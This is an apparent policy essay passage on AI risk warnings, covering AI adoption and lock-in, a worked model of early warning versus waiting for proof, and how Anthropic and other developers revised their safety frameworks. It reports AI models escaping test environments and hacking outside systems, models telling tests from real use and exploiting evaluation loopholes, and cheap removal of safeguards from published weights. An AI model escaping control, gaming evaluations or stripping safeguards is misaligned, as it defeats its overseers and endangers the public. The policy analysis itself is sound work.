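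Most of these firms could probably still change course easily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. A firm that has noticed no effect from AI would lose little by replacing it. But the survey predates most of the models released in 2026, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

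Building a data centre commits a company to selling a lot of computing, but not to any particular model. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A data centre that can train a dangerous model can also run a safe one, so a warning about how companies train or test their models does not make the buildings worthless. Suppose a company owns chips worth 10 billion dollars that last five years. Leaving them idle for a year would waste 2 billion dollars, but during a pause in training the company could use them to serve customers with its existing models. However, everyone who has lent money for a data centre has a reason to resist a warning that the world should use much less AI.

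Published model weights are the hardest layer to change. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, so such models "cannot be recalled once released" (*2026 International AI Safety Report*). Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research in which this cost as little as 200 dollars. In Arthur's model of lock-in, each new user makes a technology slightly harder to displace. A dangerous model with published weights can become permanent without many users, because a single surviving copy keeps it available.

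The most capable systems are the easiest to change, because nobody outside the laboratory depends on a model that its developer has not released. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He feared that without better safeguards criminals would misuse the model, or that it would take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Governments can obtain delays too. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

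Even an unreleased model can become hard to control. Janků notes that thieves could steal a dangerous model or its laboratory could release it by accident, and argues that governments should set limits before development begins. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments and some hacked into outside systems.

| Layer | Extent in 2026 | Change that is still cheap | What is hard to undo |
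|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | The provider alters the model on its own computers | People's habits |
| Business systems | 24.6% of US firms, 40.7% of the largest | Replacing a model that few tasks depend on | Little so far in most firms |
| Data centres | Hundreds of billions of dollars announced | Running safer models on the same chips | Debts, and the owners' interest in growth |
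| Published weights | Every copy that anyone has downloaded | Holding back the next release | All past releases |
| Most capable systems | Unreleased or not yet built | Delay, testing and redesign | Rivalry between the developers |

### Warning now or waiting for proof

Whether to warn before the evidence is conclusive depends on a few quantities, which the simple example below illustrates with hypothetical figures.

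Suppose a hazard has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm if it is. Early action would cost 20 units and prevent 90 per cent of the harm, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 900 − 20 = 70. If people act on only 30 per cent of early warnings, a warning is worth 0.3 × 70 = 21 on average. There is also a 90 per cent chance that the warning is a false alarm. If a false alarm does F units of damage by making later warnings less credible, an early warning is worth 21 − 0.9F.

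Waiting for proof avoids false alarms, but by the time a hazard is proven, people depend on the technology, and action costs 200 and prevents only 40 per cent of the harm. The net gain is still 200, but people act on a proven hazard only half the time. The hazard is real one time in ten, so waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 on average. Early warning is therefore better unless a false alarm costs more than about 12.

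The table changes the assumptions one row at a time.

| Change to the example | Early warning, before the cost of false alarms | Waiting for proof | Early warning is better if a false alarm costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| Hazard is 1% likely | −3.3 | 1 | never better |
| Hazard is 5% likely | 7.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Hazard is 20% likely | 48 | 20 | 35 |
| People act on 15% of early warnings | 10.5 | 10 | 0.6 |
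| People always act on proof | 21 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Early action costs 60 | 9 | 10 | never better |
| Late action costs 40 and prevents 80% | 21 | 38 | never better |
| Late action prevents nothing | 21 | 0 | 23 |

Below a probability of about 3.5 per cent, waiting is better even if false alarms do no harm. The difficulty of acting late matters just as much, and it differs between the layers of AI. A fault in a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers is like the row where late action is easy and effective, so people can usually wait for good evidence before raising a concern. A danger from published weights, or from a system that could escape its developer's control, is closer to the last row.

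The damage from a false alarm depends on how many more warnings people will need to hear. In the example, each percentage point of the chance that people act on an early warning is worth 0.7. The tornado survey by Trainor and colleagues linked each 10-point rise in the false-alarm rate to a fall of about 18 per cent in the odds that people acted. If one false alarm about AI had that effect, the chance of action on the next warning would fall from 30 to 26 per cent, a loss of about 2.8. The total loss would exceed 12 only if the public needed at least five more warnings. But a false alarm so embarrassing that people ignored the next warning would lose 21 at once, and waiting would be the better choice.

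The comparison so far slightly undervalues early warning, because a warner who is ignored can still argue for late action if the hazard turns out to be real. This adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 200 = 7 to the value of warning early, which makes it the better choice unless the harm from a false alarm exceeds 20.

Testing first is better still if the test is good and quick. Suppose a test is available now, while action is cheap, and gives an alarming result for 80 per cent of real hazards and 10 per cent of harmless cases. Someone who warns only after an alarming result gains 20.6 on average, almost as much as someone who always warns, but gives a false alarm only 9 per cent of the time. Ignoring the price of the test, waiting for proof would be better only if the loss from a false alarm were more than about 118. Even someone who thinks the hazard is only 1 per cent likely does slightly better with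 this test than by waiting, if that loss is less than about 5.

A poor test does not help. If it gives an alarming result for 60 per cent of real hazards and 40 per cent of harmless cases, a warner who relies on it gains 13.7 and gives a false alarm 36 per cent of the time. However much harm a false alarm does, either warning at once or waiting for proof is better than relying on the test.

People who raise safety concerns seldom face the same consequences as society does. An outspoken commentator will tend to warn too often if false alarms mostly harm other people's credibility. An employee who would be dismissed for speaking will warn too rarely, even when the warning would benefit the public far more than losing a career would harm the employee.

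### The evidence dilemma and the answers to it

The *2026 International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend specific policies.

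As their worry about entrenchment suggests, rules can be locked in as well as technologies. Once firms have built their procedures around a law and testing companies depend on it for revenue, replacing it with a better one is expensive. In the example, this would raise the cost of early action, and if that cost is above about 57, waiting is better even if false alarms cost nothing.

Other evidence in the same review weakens the case for waiting. AI models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. If proof arrived in time for only half of real hazards, the value of waiting in the example would fall from 10 to 5. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and models have since escaped from test environments at several companies.

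In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for a clear warning. They argue that one may never come, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think the AI most likely to cause a visible disaster is a fairly weak one, and that people could draw the wrong lesson from that disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. NASA traced the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire and went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts, but AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to a faulty part. They conclude that governments should halt frontier AI development now.

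Their doubts about public reactions have proved partly right. They wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met earlier warning signs with "a collective shrug". The response to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was much stronger, but politicians have done little since. The argument that no useful warning will come depends on AI going from harmless to unstoppable in one step. Partial failures are more likely if AI's abilities improve unevenly, because a system may be good enough at hacking to escape from a test but still bad at avoiding notice.

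Others in AI safety expect such incidents and want to prepare for them. An incident can make politicians consider measures that seemed absurd a month earlier, but they still have to decide which ones to adopt. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans already knew that it was testing long-range missiles. The launch frightened them into speeding up their own research. People who want an AI incident to lead to restraint therefore need workable rules, and supporters for them, before it happens.

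*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what to do after one. There is too little preparation because everybody benefits from it but only a few organisations pay for it. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments show one another in advance how they would respond to particular events, including how they would reach their decisions. The proposal borrows from nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

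Preparing to act once a hazard is proven can be worth more than an early warning. If preparation raised the chance of action after proof from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share of harm that late action prevents from 40 to 60 per cent, waiting would be worth 32 instead of 10. Even after subtracting 5 for the cost of preparation, society would do better than with an early warning, and there would be no false alarms. This works only for hazards that leave time to respond. Planning for incidents also gives people a reason to hope for one, and perhaps to exaggerate an ambiguous event.

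Other scholars regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold over decades because organisations change slowly. They think numerical estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events and no reliable model to base them on. This is a serious objection to the example above, where the best choice depends on whether the probability is 1 or 10 per cent. Their first priorities would be to reduce the uncertainty by funding research and requiring companies to report failures, and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against hacking would be useful whether or not AI proves hard to control.

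They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and make many products depend on the same few models. If they are right, some early action costs much more than 20. The figures on business use support their view that AI spreads slowly through the economy. The escapes of summer 2026 count against their view that the risks come mainly from deployment, because the models were still in their developers' test environments. However, better defences at the outside organisations would have reduced the damage.

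The two views conflict most over whether to publish model weights. Scholars who regard AI as a normal technology cautiously favour releasing models openly, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But governments cannot recall models that have already been released. These scholars also prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong, which is a reason to hold back the weights of the most capable models until outsiders have tested them.

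Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He thinks a halt is not feasible and would give up great benefits, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators working within companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability, because it depends on what developers and governments do. In the example, careful developers could lower the 10 per cent. This is true, but an outsider still has to guess how careful they will be.

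### Predictions and conditional warnings

People who warn about an AI danger can answer the argument that years of safe use prove them wrong if they said beforehand when they expected the danger. Someone who says in 2026 that a danger should not appear before 2030 has explained the quiet years in advance, but the same explanation first given in 2030 sounds like an excuse. The prediction should also include a probability. If a warner gives ten independent events a 30 per cent chance each, about three should happen, and there is less than a 3 per cent chance that none will. Ten misses would therefore be good evidence that the warner exaggerated, but a single miss would be almost no evidence.

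The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own predictions every year. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) mentions that he correctly predicted that Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm would fail and that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1. He chose which successes to mention, and it is not known whether such scorecards make readers trust a forecaster more. People who warn about AI could also publish and grade predictions about the steps they expect before a disaster, such as the year in which a model will first be able to copy itself to another computer unaided. They would then build a track record without waiting for the disaster.

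A conditional warning names a circumstance instead of a date, as in "a model that can find flaws in most banking software will be dangerous to release without safeguards". Years of safe use of weaker models are no evidence against this warning, because the condition was not met. Chatbot users who find their assistant harmless can agree with it without giving anything up today. However, a vague condition can make it impossible to prove the warner wrong, so the warner should specify a test and say what result would count. Students in the frost experiment made better decisions when they knew the probability, which is some indirect evidence that conditional warnings work. But a condition is different from a probability, so conditional warnings need their own experiment.

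### What became of if-then commitments

An if-then commitment adds a promised response to a conditional warning. In Holden Karnofsky's general form, if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes his argument that these commitments let people prepare for a catastrophe without agreeing on whether it is near. Dependence on a technology makes people reluctant to believe warnings about it, and if-then commitments address this problem because a company can accept the rule before it has to give anything up.

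Anthropic published the first major AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that passed certain thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, would require stricter safeguards, and the company would pause if it could not provide them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and nine other companies followed. The policy led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar frameworks.

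On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It paid for laboratory trials, but by the time they finished it had more powerful models. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. In effect, it had a poor test of the kind described above.

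Competition was the other reason. An Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Accepting the rule was easy in 2023, when the company was small, but honouring it became harder as the company grew, as one would expect with lock-in. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

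Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe two faults in the original policy. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so the promise had always been weaker than it looked. The company also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about a promise than to keep one that nobody will follow, but add that some people have lost trust in the company. Participants in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still disagree about whether if-then commitments ever implied that a company would pause alone.

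Other companies have also weakened their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 75 per cent of 306 significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that accelerates research, and used a doubling of the pace as an example. The next version dropped the figure, and the company's announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

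Zhu found that 64 per cent of significant changes, including new commitments, could not be identified from the companies' own accounts. The share was 70 per cent for weakened commitments and 52 per cent for strengthened ones. If a vague mention was enough, the overall share fell to 30 per cent. These estimates are rough because AI models helped to classify the changes and nobody other than Zhu independently checked the results, but the broad pattern held when other models repeated the work.

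Someone other than the company therefore needs to hold it to its if-then commitments. California already requires developers to justify significant changes, but the justification need not list what has changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up comparison alongside each new version of its policy, but it did not do so for the February revision, its largest.

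Anthropic has replaced part of the old policy with nonbinding, dated public goals. One was to build an automated method that could defeat the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons more effectively than paid outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal is easier to check than an ambiguous threshold, but the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

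### Independence, openness and cost

Independent testing helps with suspicion about a company's motives, because people can believe the result without trusting the company. The best evidence that it persuades people is that belief in the harms of smoking rose around the time of the 1964 report, which was written by a committee the tobacco industry had helped to vet. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop, which should make it harder to hide a bad result. But a company that chooses its evaluators can replace them, and some sceptics already distrust METR's ties to Anthropic. The 1964 committee was more convincing because the government appointed it. Independence cannot make up for a poor test, and an honest evaluator may have to report that the result is ambiguous.

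Disclosing one's stakes helps listeners more than it helps most warners. Warners with nothing to gain become more convincing by showing it, while those with a stake lose influence by disclosing it, though they would lose more if somebody else revealed it. Emery Hayhurst's defence of leaded petrol looks much worse because few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation paid him. Zhu's paper is a better model. It discloses that Anthropic's AI models helped to classify the changes, and its findings about Anthropic are unflattering, so readers can see that any bias in the company's favour did not decide the outcome.

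Protecting insiders weakens the objection that somebody would have spoken sooner. It makes warnings more likely and silence more informative, because silence means little when employees cannot speak. A company with safe products should therefore want its staff to be free to criticise it. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and a rule against retaliation. But reports made through such a channel go to the company's own managers, so the public cannot tell whether nobody has complained or the managers have ignored the complaints. The Saranac Laboratory's scientists needed the right to publish, which an internal channel would not have given them.

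People who give warnings can answer the charge of marketing most directly by giving something up. The strength of this evidence depends on how often someone who did not believe the warning would make the same sacrifice. Suppose a company that fears its own model would delay it half the time, and an outsider initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the company's fear is sincere. If companies without such fears would delay a model only 5 per cent of the time, a delay raises the outsider's belief to 53 per cent. If they would delay one 20 per cent of the time, for ordinary technical reasons that they call caution, it rises only to 22 per cent. The experiment with the criminal who argued for stronger courts supports the general idea, but no study has measured how the public interprets a delayed product.

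*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the November delay as a pause on new advanced models until safety measures catch up. Limiting employees' use of the model is probably more convincing than the delay, because a company that only wanted publicity could delay the release and still let its staff benefit from the model. However, six weeks is short, and a pause would be much more persuasive if the company kept to it while a competitor was overtaking it. Amodei has indicated that Anthropic will not let that happen by pausing alone.
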